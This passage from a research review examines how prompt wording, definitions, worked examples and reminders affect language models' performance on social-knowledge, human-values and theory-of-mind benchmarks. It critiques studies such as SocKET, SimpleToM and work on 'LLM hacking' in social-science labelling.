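Labelling habits are probably not the whole explanation, though. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on each task and checked how well its predictions correlated with the labels of every other task. They found strong correlations within three categories of task (offensiveness, sentiment and emotion, and social factors). Models trained on a dataset of toxic comments even predicted abuse aimed at individuals better than a model trained on that task itself. This would be hard to explain if training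 taught only the habits of one group of annotators. Correlations were scarce within humor and trustworthiness, so the fine-tuned scores in those categories are weaker evidence of general social knowledge.

The conclusion that prompting does not draw out correct social knowledge is therefore too broad. The results show that one short question was not enough to get most 2023 models to agree with human labels, but not whether a better question would have worked. Even with the short question, FLAN-T5-XXL and GPT-3.5 did much better than chance. Choi and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's performance to its training on more than 1,000 tasks. Some of those tasks may have resembled SocKET's, since the original FLAN collection included film-review sentences that are also in SocKET.

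### Academic and social intelligence

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, asked whether models that do well on exams also give good social advice. They built 500 four-option questions from posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. In one, a roommate's boyfriend has stayed for over a month and gone through the writer's belongings, and the question is what the writer can do. The right option is to check the lease, involve the landlord and ask for a lock. One wrong option says the writer may feel frustrated and violated, which is true but does not answer the question.

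GPT-3.5 scored highest of the 13 models, at 55.2%. GPT-4 scored 54.4%, although it was ahead on all nine academic tests in the study. Xu and colleagues found that social scores correlated less with academic scores than academic scores did with each other. They concluded that social and academic intelligence are distinct in language models.

The comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only weakly supports this. They differ by only four questions, which is well within chance. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answer key by condensing the five most popular replies to each post. This may have favored it, but it also wrote some of the wrong options, so style alone would not have revealed the answer. The base model davinci scored 0.4%, when guessing would score 25%. It must have failed almost entirely on the form of the answer, so its score doesn't measure its social intelligence.

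The answer key also treats popular opinion as correct. Xu and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each model and found that the most common fault in most models was being "superficially friendly", for example recommending tolerance however serious the harm. That is bad advice in some cases, but if the forum's readers like blunt advice, a reasonable but gentler answer will also be marked wrong.

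Xu and colleagues also added personality descriptions to the prompt. All six models tested this way did better when told they were disagreeable than when told they were agreeable. GPT-3.5 scored 43.6% when told it was calm and 60.0% when told it was open-minded. It also scored 58.3% when told it was close-minded, so open-mindedness itself probably didn't cause the improvement. These descriptions added nothing about the situation, yet they changed the score by up to 16 points, far more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

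### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover some of SocKET's tasks, and fine-tuned models have lost their large lead on some of these. *Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested newer models on several datasets, three of which SocKET also uses. The table compares the newer models' scores, from prompts that ask only for a label, with DeBERTa's scores from 2023. All scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

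| Task | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen 3.7 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text humorous? | 93 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 93.4 |
| Is the tweet ironic? | 80 | 79.0 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 71 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 68.1 |

The test items may not be the same, so differences of a few points mean little. But Zhang and Yu did not train any of the three prompted models on these tasks, and all three came close to DeBERTa's score or passed it. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help. Across the whole study, it raised the score in 17 of 40 comparisons and lowered it in 23.

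Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, made a more careful comparison, using ten social media datasets in five languages, where each text has only one of four possible emotions. Besides ordinary language models, they tested decision models, which take a question and a list of answers and return a probability for each answer. This format rules out the invalid answers that many models gave on SocKET.

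The three best systems without task training, two decision models and GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point below a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The test sets were too small to rule out a true gap of 4 or 5 points, and on individual datasets either approach could lead by up to 22 points. The same three systems beat models fine-tuned on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points. Fine-tuning therefore helped much less on texts from another source, as would happen if the models had learned one group's labelling habits. Differences in language and platform probably contributed too.

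The template also mattered less. Scores for the three leading systems had a standard deviation of about one point across prompts, although Piccolo and colleagues found the small Qwen3.5-2B clearly unstable. Using a single template is no longer a serious problem for strong models on simple emotion labels.

Fine-tuning still beats prompting on some tasks. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, it did so by a wide margin only on the largest dataset, where the model had the most labels to learn from. On posts about anxiety, *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Outside social language, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models clearly beat much larger prompted ones at classifying political texts.

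Labels that depend on a subtle definition are still difficult for models. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) asked models to judge how sentences portray people's warmth and competence. No prompted model exceeded 50% accuracy on the detailed labels, and GPT-5.2 did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o.

Worked examples lowered scores on warmth and competence in one study, but in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), prompts with worked examples were best or tied for best for seven of eight models on both politeness and offensiveness. They cut Claude Haiku 4.5's error on offensiveness from 28.9% to 5.3%. A few examples can hardly teach a model what an insult is, so they more likely showed it what these annotators counted as offensive.

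The link between model size and score was stronger in *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of social customs in Bangladesh, including how to address people and name relatives. Within the same family, larger models consistently did better. LLaMA's accuracy on kinship rose from 31.9% with 8 billion parameters to 51.0% with 70 billion. Such questions depend on specific facts, which larger models tend to store more of, so the result may not apply to judging tone.

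Social skill also involves more than choosing the right label. Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025), in *SI-Bench*, used real conversations from a social networking app and found that the best models outscored a human expert at analysing the situation but wrote worse replies than people did. *APRiL* (2026) tested 12 models on Chinese-language situations and found a similar split. People scored below the models' averages on analysis but above them on responding. Adding a model's own analysis to its prompt improved its responses, so the model had understood something about the situation that it did not use when replying without the analysis. Analyses written by human annotators helped even more, which suggests that the models' understanding was also incomplete.

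## Adding definitions, motives and background to prompts about people

A prompt that states the task and lists the labels is usually enough for film reviews. Social categories are harder because people disagree about what counts as rude or boastful, and because the purpose of a remark often depends on facts the speaker leaves out. Researchers have therefore tried adding more to the prompt. A definition clarifies the label, for example by limiting "toxic" to comments that would drive people out of a discussion. Background supplies facts about the case, such as that a link in a post leads to an animal shelter. Some additions contain no new information and only direct the model to something it may already be able to work out, such as the writer's motive. As with the film-review instructions, a gain from such an addition suggests that the model already had the ability.

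### Definitions on social media tasks

Mu and colleagues gave six tweet-classification tasks to GPT-3.5 and to OpenAssistant-LLaMA, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Their basic prompt for bragging was "Identify whether or not a tweet includes a bragging statement", plus the permitted replies. The more elaborate prompts added one of the following:

- a description of the task and labels, for example that "pro vaccine" tweets "express a positive opinion regarding the vaccination"
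- one labelled tweet for each label
- the words "Recall this paper:" and the title of the paper that had introduced the dataset

They concluded that detailed prompts were not necessary. This is fair for the titles and the examples, which lowered GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on most of the tasks. The effect of the descriptions varied much more. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for prompts with the instruction before the tweet.

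| Task | GPT-3.5, basic | GPT-3.5, described | OpenAssistant, basic | OpenAssistant, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 88.7 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 65.2 |
| Stance on vaccines | 73.6 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 73.6 |
| Bragging | 66.2 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 48.2 |
| Stance on rumors | 33.3 | 45.7 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Sarcasm | 59.7 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 49.9 |
| Hate speech | 69.1 | 72.1 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

Descriptions helped GPT-3.5 most on the rumor task, where the model must decide whether a reply supports, denies, queries or comments on a claim. Every reply is a comment in the ordinary sense, so that label especially needs a definition. Descriptions also gave GPT-3.5 its highest accuracy on four of the six tasks, which is evidence against calling them unnecessary.

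OpenAssistant's drop on bragging probably has little to do with its understanding of the word. Its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.4%, about the score for always answering "not bragging", so it must have given that answer almost every time.

Changing only a label's name could matter as much as describing the label. When Mu and colleagues replaced "sarcasm" with "ironic", GPT-3.5's macro-F1 rose from 59.7 to 67.2, although adding the full description had lowered it. On rumors, using "backing", "dismiss" and "questioning" as labels raised OpenAssistant's score from 27.9 to 43.8 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 33.3 to 30.2. A label's name works as a very short definition, and a synonym may be closer to what the annotators meant or to what the model learned.

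Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, separated the effect of definitions from that of other choices. Each prompt included definitions or left them out, requested a label or numerical scores, requested an explanation or not, and was either long or concise. The tasks were to annotate toxicity, sentiment, stance on rumors and the framing of news headlines. Combining the choices gave 16 prompts per task, except for sentiment, which had eight because its dataset came without definitions. The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B, and collected 362,928 annotations.

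One concise prompt for toxicity began "Perform data annotation by determining if the text is toxic or not." Another version defined a toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment likely to make individuals leave discussion". The human annotators had used the same definitions.

Adding definitions to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53.2% to 67.8% on news frames and from 69.5% to 73.1% on toxicity. Scholars had created the nine frames, which include "public opinion" and "society and culture", to classify headlines about gun violence. The names alone don't show how the scholars separated these two categories, so a large gain from defining the labels is unsurprising.

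Definitions made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's results on rumors. But Atreja and colleagues had used GPT-3 to shorten their prompts, and they counted at least one concise rumor prompt as including definitions when it only tells the model to choose from four classes. The comparison may therefore have missed some benefit of definitions.

The other two models gave fewer valid answers when definitions made the instructions longer. Falcon-7B's share of valid answers on news frames fell from 65.0% to 37.7%. PaLM 2 already refused to answer for most of the headlines, and with definitions it gave valid answers for only 0.7% of them, or about ten per prompt. Its accuracy appeared to rise from 62% to 76% only because Atreja and colleagues left invalid answers out of the calculation.

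Since then, according to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), research on labelling text with language models has focused more on how to design prompts than on whether models can match people.

### Nineteen human values

In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested definitions on a much harder set of labels. These were the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including achievement, tradition and several kinds of security. Annotators had marked which values appear in each of 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. For instance, "We need to do more to protect the environment" expresses "Universalism: nature". A sentence can express several values, but about half of the sentences express none.

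Yeste and Rosso prompted four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four styles. The prompts named the values but included no examples.

| Style | Main wording |
|---|---|
| Direct | "List only the basic values that are clearly expressed or implied" |
| Question and answer | "Which basic human values are present in the SENTENCE?" |
| Hidden reasoning | "Think step-by-step" about the values, "but do not reveal your reasoning" |
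| Definition | 19 one-line definitions, then "Identify which of the above values the SENTENCE relates to" |

The definition of "Face", for example, is "Maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation". These are the macro-F1 scores (from 0 to 1) for the sentences Yeste and Rosso used to choose between prompts.

| Model | Direct | Question and answer | Hidden reasoning | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
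| Gemma 2 9B | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.163 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.177 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.068 |

The definition prompt worked best for three of the models, and the direct prompt for Qwen. A name like "Face" could mean many things, so some of the gain probably came from clarifying the labels. But the definition prompt also asked a looser question. A sentence can "relate to" a value without clearly expressing or implying it, so this wording may have led the models to list more values. That could raise the score even if the definitions didn't help, because models lose points on this task mainly by missing the rare values. A direct prompt with the same looser question would have separated the two effects.

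It is also unclear whether the definitions gave the models any new information. Every prompt style included an instruction to use Schwartz's taxonomy, so a model that had learned the theory could have recalled the definitions without being given them.

The hidden-reasoning prompt never did best, but this is weak evidence about the value of reasoning because the models had to reply with only a list of values and could not write out any steps.

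Worked examples helped less than definitions. Yeste and Rosso report that scores rose with the number of examples. This is true when the comparison starts from one example, but the result is weaker when it starts from none.

| Model, with definitions | No examples | 1 example | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.215 | 0.204 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.177 | 0.085 | 0.168 |

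A single example lowered all three scores, and Ministral's score was still lower with twenty examples than with none. One example shows at most a few of the 19 values and may suggest that the others are unlikely.

Trained classifiers did better than any of the prompted models. On the final test sentences, Gemma scored 0.238 with definitions, 20 examples and a separate filter that removed sentences unlikely to express any value. A fine-tuned DeBERTa that also used counts of psychologically relevant words scored 0.320, and three DeBERTa models voting together scored 0.332.

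About two fifths of the gap between 0.238 and 0.320 comes from the classifier's cut-off, which has nothing to do with understanding values. A classifier gives each value a probability and reports the values above the cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the same DeBERTa model scored 0.288. Yeste and Rosso lowered the cut-off to about 0.25 so that the model would report rare values more often. This change could help the prompted models only a little, because their outputs were close to a plain yes or no for each value.

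Training data doesn't fully explain the rest. Gemma scored 0.236 after fine-tuning on the roughly 45,000 training sentences, hardly better than the 0.233 it reached with 20 examples and no filter. Some values are also hard for any model to find in a single sentence. A DeBERTa trained on the text alone scored 0.578 on protecting nature, which has a distinctive vocabulary, and 0.021 on humility, which appears in only 107 training sentences.

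### How competent a speaker sounds

How competent someone sounds depends on the situation, so a one-line definition can't settle it. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) uses as a benchmark an experiment in which 371 people read short dialogues. In one, Jamie says that a stolen bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500", speaking either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is thinking of buying one. The participants rated Jamie from 1 to 7 on competence, helpfulness and four other traits. Precise speakers seemed more competent, especially when the situation called for precision.

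Mühlenbernd gave the same dialogues to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark has ten effects. Five are differences between precise and approximate speakers, and five are differences in how much precision matters in the two situations. For each effect, he divided the size of the model's difference, $\Delta_M$, by the size of the human one, $\Delta_H$. He then averaged how far these ratios were from 1:

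$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\frac{|\Delta_{M,i}|}{|\Delta_{H,i}|} - 1\,\right|$$

Suppose people rate the precise speaker 0.8 points more competent and a model gives a difference of 1.6 points. The ratio is 2 and the error is 1. If people see a difference of 0.5 in helpfulness and the model gives 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and the error is 0.2. The average error over these two effects is 0.6. A model that gave every speaker the same rating would have ratios of 0 and an average error of 1.

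The minimal prompt gave the dialogue and asked for a rating. A second prompt put a solved example before it, in which someone says that a meeting starts "at around 9". The example explains that an approximate answer can be appropriate and polite, and gives the speaker 6 out of 7 for politeness. This was meant to make the model consider what else the speaker could have said. A third prompt added this reminder to the question:

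```
The same utterance can arise from different speaker knowledge
states and motivations.
```

It then told the model to list two or three plausible reasons for the wording and give a "balanced social evaluation of the speaker". A fourth prompt combined the example and the reminder. The table shows the error for each prompt.

| Model | Minimal | Alternative wordings | Knowledge and motives | Both |
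|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.393 | 0.348 | 0.402 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.538 | 0.720 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.480 | 2.094 | 0.848 | 1.338 |

Under every prompt, including the minimal one, all three models predicted the direction of all ten effects correctly but got their size wrong. For example, they predicted that saying "about $500" to an insurance agent makes the speaker sound less competent, but misjudged how much less. Under the minimal prompt, Gemini exaggerated the effects so much that its error was larger than if it had given everyone the same rating.

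The reminder about knowledge and motives helped the two models that tended to exaggerate and slightly hurt GPT-4o-mini, which did not exaggerate. For Claude, the reminder probably did more than move all the ratings towards the middle, which the word "balanced" might have done without any reasoning about motives. Such a shift would reduce exaggeration but leave the order of the ratings unchanged, and Claude's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.849 to 0.920. The prompt also included an instruction to list reasons, but the models had to reply with only a number, so they could not include those reasons in their replies.

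The printed prompts also ask about different traits. The minimal example, meant to measure competence, asks how "confident" Jamie sounds, while the longer prompt asks how "competent". If Mühlenbernd ran them as printed, this difference accounts for part of the change in the competence ratings.

The reminder doesn't define competence, supply missing facts or describe what Jamie knows or wants, so any improvement it caused came from knowledge the models already had.

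### The writer's goal

Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, call what they add to prompts knowledge, but the model normally writes it itself. They draw on attribution theory from psychology, which studies whether people explain behavior by a person's aims or by the situation. They tested small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma on tweets about natural disasters. One task was to decide whether a tweet seeks or offers help, and another was to identify its theme, such as donations or damaged infrastructure.

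Their baseline prompt already defined the labels and ended with the hint "Let's think step by step." For the help task, they first had the model state the writer's goal, then added that statement to the prompt with a new hint, "Let's think step by step about the user's goal." For the theme task, they used a summary of the tweet instead of the goal.

One tweet reads "Anyone with #Horses that need #shelter from the #lilacfire", followed by a link. Under the baseline prompt, Llama 3 classified it as a request for shelter. With the new prompt, it first wrote that the goal was to connect horse owners with a place that could take their animals, then correctly chose "help-offering".

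On tweets about two Californian wildfires, stating the goal raised Llama 3's macro-F1 from 80.8 to 88.7 for one fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 for the other. Mistral's rose from 77.6 to 81.8 and from 79.4 to 87.4. Summaries helped less with themes, adding 1 to 5 points on the English tweets. In other languages, the method gave the best score in 8 of 12 cases.

The extra step alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Salemi and colleagues also tried telling the models to remove bias from their answer and answer again, and this lowered the scores of both Llama 3 and Mistral on the wildfire tweets. The content of the step seems to matter, but here the step is very close to the question. Stating the goal of a tweet is nearly the same as saying whether the writer wants help or is offering it, so the model answers in its own words before it has to choose a label.

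The results also don't suggest that the models lacked facts. Llama 3 scored 84.5 on one of the fires when given another model's goals, better than with no goal but worse than with its own. With another model's goals, Gemma did slightly better on that fire and slightly worse on the other. Human reviewers judged 98% of the generated statements faithful to the tweets, so the statements mostly restated what a reader could infer. To test whether the models lacked knowledge, a prompt would have to include information from outside the tweet, such as the contents of the linked page.

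### What template choice does to research conclusions

Social scientists often use a model's labels to compare groups or periods, so a prompt that changes the labels can change a finding. When Atreja and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain its answers, the share of film reviews it called neutral rose from 19.7% to 54.4%. Human annotators had called 17.6% neutral. A researcher measuring public opinion would have reported far more indifference with the prompt that asked for explanations than with the one that didn't.

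A prompt can also change a conclusion when it affects both groups equally. Suppose 60 of 200 posts in one forum are rude, and 40 of 200 in another. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Now suppose a narrow definition of rudeness makes the model miss a third of the rude posts in each forum, without wrongly flagging any others. It finds 40 rude posts in the first forum and 27 in the second, the p-value rises to 0.08, and the researcher reports no significant difference.

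Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, covering topics such as politeness, political ideology and misinformation. For each task they ran five to seven plausible prompts, some from earlier studies and some paraphrased, on 18 models, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones, first with the human labels and then with each set of model labels.

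They counted an error whenever the model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human ones. The labels could produce a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), miss one that the human labels showed (a false negative), or reverse its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{reversal rate}}{2}$$

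The risk of a wrong conclusion was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Reporting "no difference" every time, without reading any of the texts, would also carry a 50% risk. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for ideology and framing with some models. Even when the labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

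Baumann and colleagues found that a dishonest researcher could choose models and prompts to produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and to reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. The researcher could choose from all 18 models, including very weak ones, so these figures overstate what someone could do by rewording the prompt for one good model.

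The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in errors, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's accuracy. No style of prompt was much safer than the others across all the hypotheses, but a new prompt could still reverse the conclusion about a particular hypothesis, so this result is compatible with the shift that Atreja and colleagues found. The strongest predictor of error was how close the result was to the threshold for significance. Near a p-value of 0.05, error rates approached 70%. Some of those errors are less serious than they sound, because a change from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as an error.

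The risk in real projects may also be higher than these figures, because Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. A definition would matter most for those texts.

Checking against human labels was a better safeguard than refining the prompt. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false positive rate to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers simply mixed human and model labels. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the model's errors reduced false positives to the expected level, but raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points.

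## Knowing what a person believes and predicting what that person will do

People act on what they believe, even when it is false. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want, and to use that knowledge. Psychologists often test it in children with the Sally-Anne task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and Anne moves it under the couch while Sally is out. To pass, a child must predict that Sally will look on the table, even though the child knows the sandwich is under the couch.

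GPT-3 had trouble tracking what people in a story believed. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested it on short stories about moved objects, with solved examples in the prompt. In one story, James leaves the room and Jackson moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry. The largest GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of questions about where an object was, but at most 60% of questions about where people thought it was, for which guessing would score 50%. With four examples, it seemed to default to the object's latest location. It also scored 55% on a three-option test of everyday social situations, more than 30 points below people, and often confused the people involved. For example, after Aubrey earned extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, GPT-3 predicted that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation.

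GPT-4 later solved 75% of one set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Hu and colleagues. But models that had passed such tasks could still fail when the tasks were changed slightly. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and several models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. They gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. People also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that someone lacks theory of mind.

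### Three questions about one story

Many of these tests contain phrases such as "does not notice", which give away who knows what. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leaves such phrases out of its stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The reader has to realize that nobody can see into a closed can. Each story has two sentences and comes with three two-option questions.

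| Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: is Mary likely to know about the mold? | yes, no | no |
| Behavior: what will she probably do next? | pay, report the mold | pay |
| Judgment: she paid, so how would you describe that? | reasonable, not reasonable | reasonable |

The belief question is explicit because it asks directly what Mary knows. The other two are applied questions, since answering them correctly requires using what she knows to predict or judge her behavior.

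Four language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, including faulty second-hand goods, locked phones and misconduct that nobody saw. Three crowdworkers checked that each story's hidden fact was unexpected and hard to notice, and that one of the two actions suited only a person who knew the fact and the other only a person who didn't. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories that all three workers accepted on every point. The workers did not check the judgment question, so its answer key rests on the researchers' own reasoning.

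Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, adding newer ones such as GPT-5 after the first version of the paper. These are some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Belief | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
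| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o almost always recognized that a person like Mary was unaware of the problem, but half the time it predicted that she would act as if she knew. It then judged most people unreasonable for doing what an unaware person would do. The best results came from models that reason before they answer, but OpenAI's o1, which also does this, scored only 58.8% on behavior and 32.5% on judgment. Those scores were well below its preview version's, and a higher reasoning setting added only about a point to each. Gu and colleagues also collected human answers for 50 of the stories. People did well on all three questions, with a much smaller drop from belief to judgment.

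The behavior scores also varied greatly between situations. Models did best on stories about health products, such as one in which a sports therapist praises a cream to an athlete while knowing it contains a banned substance. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert to health risks. A simpler possibility is that the therapist is plainly hiding something, which makes the athlete's ignorance easier to notice. Even then, models that correctly predicted the athlete would buy the cream tended to call the purchase unreasonable.

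### Reminders and instructions

Gu and colleagues then tried several ways to help three of the models. One was a system instruction (a standing instruction that precedes the question) to consider "the mental state of all the entities involved". Another was a chain-of-thought prompt, an instruction to think step by step. They also made a more specific version of each by adding "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of".

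For the last kind of help, a reminder, the researchers first asked the model the belief question, then put that question and the model's answer into the prompt above the behavior or judgment question. The table shows accuracy in percent on behavior (B) and judgment (J).

| Help | GPT-4o, B | GPT-4o, J | Llama-3.1-405B, B | Llama-3.1-405B, J | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
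| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| General system instruction | 47.3 | 14.9 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 27.1 |
| System instruction on awareness | 68.6 | 20.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 88.9 | 52.2 |
| Step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 57.2 | 35.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Step by step on awareness | 87.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 79.9 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder | 82.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Reminder and step by step on awareness | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 90.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

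The general system instruction did little. Step-by-step reasoning helped unevenly, and one of GPT-4o's answers shows why. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The model must predict whether the neighbor will offer to help or will keep away and alert animal control. GPT-4o first wrote that the snake was hidden. It then wrote that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would put safety first, and it chose animal control. None of its steps addressed how the neighbor could know about the snake.

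When the prompt also mentioned awareness, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor did not know about the snake and correctly predicted an offer of help. That instruction contains no facts about Emily or her neighbor, so, as with the film-review instructions, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. But the instruction also identifies the consideration that will decide the answer, and someone asking an ordinary question would rarely think to add such an instruction. Hu and colleagues distinguish theory of mind that a model shows when prompted from theory of mind that it uses spontaneously, and the scores without help measure the spontaneous kind.

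Other researchers have built the same hint into their methods. *PICTURE* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to identify which events a character knows about before answering the main question.

### Another reading of "reasonable"

The judgment scores are too low to come from guessing. On 1,147 two-option questions, guessing would almost always give a score between 47% and 53%, so a model that scores 15.3% must be consistently choosing "not reasonable".

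These models may have understood what Mary knew and read the question differently. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or given all the facts. Given all the facts, buying moldy chips is a bad purchase, whether or not she knows about the mold. The wording encourages this second reading because it contrasts what Mary did with reporting the moldy chips, which suggests that she could have reported them.

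The written form of the story may have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect the details in a text to be there for a reason. Someone watching Mary in the supermarket would not see the mold either, but a reader learns about it in the first sentence.

One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers fits this explanation. In the story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, hidden by his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. When told to consider awareness, Claude noted that the coworker might not know about the bite. It still judged the expectation unreasonable, whatever the coworker knew, because people may have reasons to decline. The answer key disagrees, but Claude's answer is a defensible opinion about manners and doesn't prove that it misunderstood what the coworker knew.

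Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on the three models, including whether it was "wrong" of the person to choose one action over the other. Accuracy never rose above 30%. A simple preference for "no" is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, since "no" is the correct answer when the question is whether Mary did wrong. But the alternative questions they print all keep the contrast between the two actions, and none asks whether she acted reasonably given what she knew. That wording would settle which reading the models were using, although it would also give them a strong hint.

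A different reading of "reasonable" can't explain the errors in predicting behavior, because the question of what Mary will do next has only one sensible reading. People also seem to have understood the judgment question as the researchers intended. If a model interprets an ordinary word differently from most of its users, it will give them bad answers even if it can identify exactly what Mary believes.

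### When the correct answer never changes

The main character in every story is unaware of the hidden fact, so the correct answer to the belief question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100% without reading the story. Some small models may have scored well this way. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on belief, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, but only 22.1% on behavior.

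Gu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that only a false belief can distinguish reasoning about a person from reasoning about the world. If Mary knew about the mold, a model could correctly predict that she would report it without considering her beliefs. That is a good reason to include false beliefs, but with some stories in which the person knows the truth, the test would also identify a model that assumes everyone is ignorant.

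The applied scores of small models also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgment, higher than GPT-5's 40.0%, but its judgments were almost unrelated to its predictions. It got both questions right for about 21.6% of the stories, close to the 21.0% expected if the two answers were unrelated (0.385 for prediction × 0.546 for judgment).

### What the reminder supplies

To answer the behavior question about Mary, a model must recall that she doesn't know about the mold and then predict what someone in her position would do. A reminder supplies the belief, so Claude's rise from 67.0% to 96.9% shows that it could predict the behavior once it had the belief, and that its errors usually came from failing to recall the belief unprompted. GPT-4o's judgment score is harder to explain this way, because its prompt contained the correct belief for almost every story and it still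 called most of the actions unreasonable.

Reminders can also change scores for reasons that have little to do with belief. GPT-3.5 got most of the belief questions wrong, so most of its reminders stated that the person knew about the problem. Using this information should have led it to judge more people unreasonable, but it judged fewer people unreasonable, and its accuracy rose from 29.1% to 53.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had correct reminders for 88% of the stories, but its judgment accuracy fell from 54.6% to 27.2%.

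A "yes" or "no" carried over from the reminder could explain both changes. The "yes" in most of GPT-3.5's reminders may have made "reasonable" more likely, and the "no" in most of Llama's may have made "not reasonable" more likely. The larger models moved in the opposite direction from Llama after the same "no", so they probably did use the content of the reminder.

### Missing ability or unused knowledge

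*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) proposes two hypotheses about the gap between explicit and applied questions. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or they may have the relevant knowledge but not use it consistently. If the second hypothesis is right, the right kind of help should recover that knowledge.

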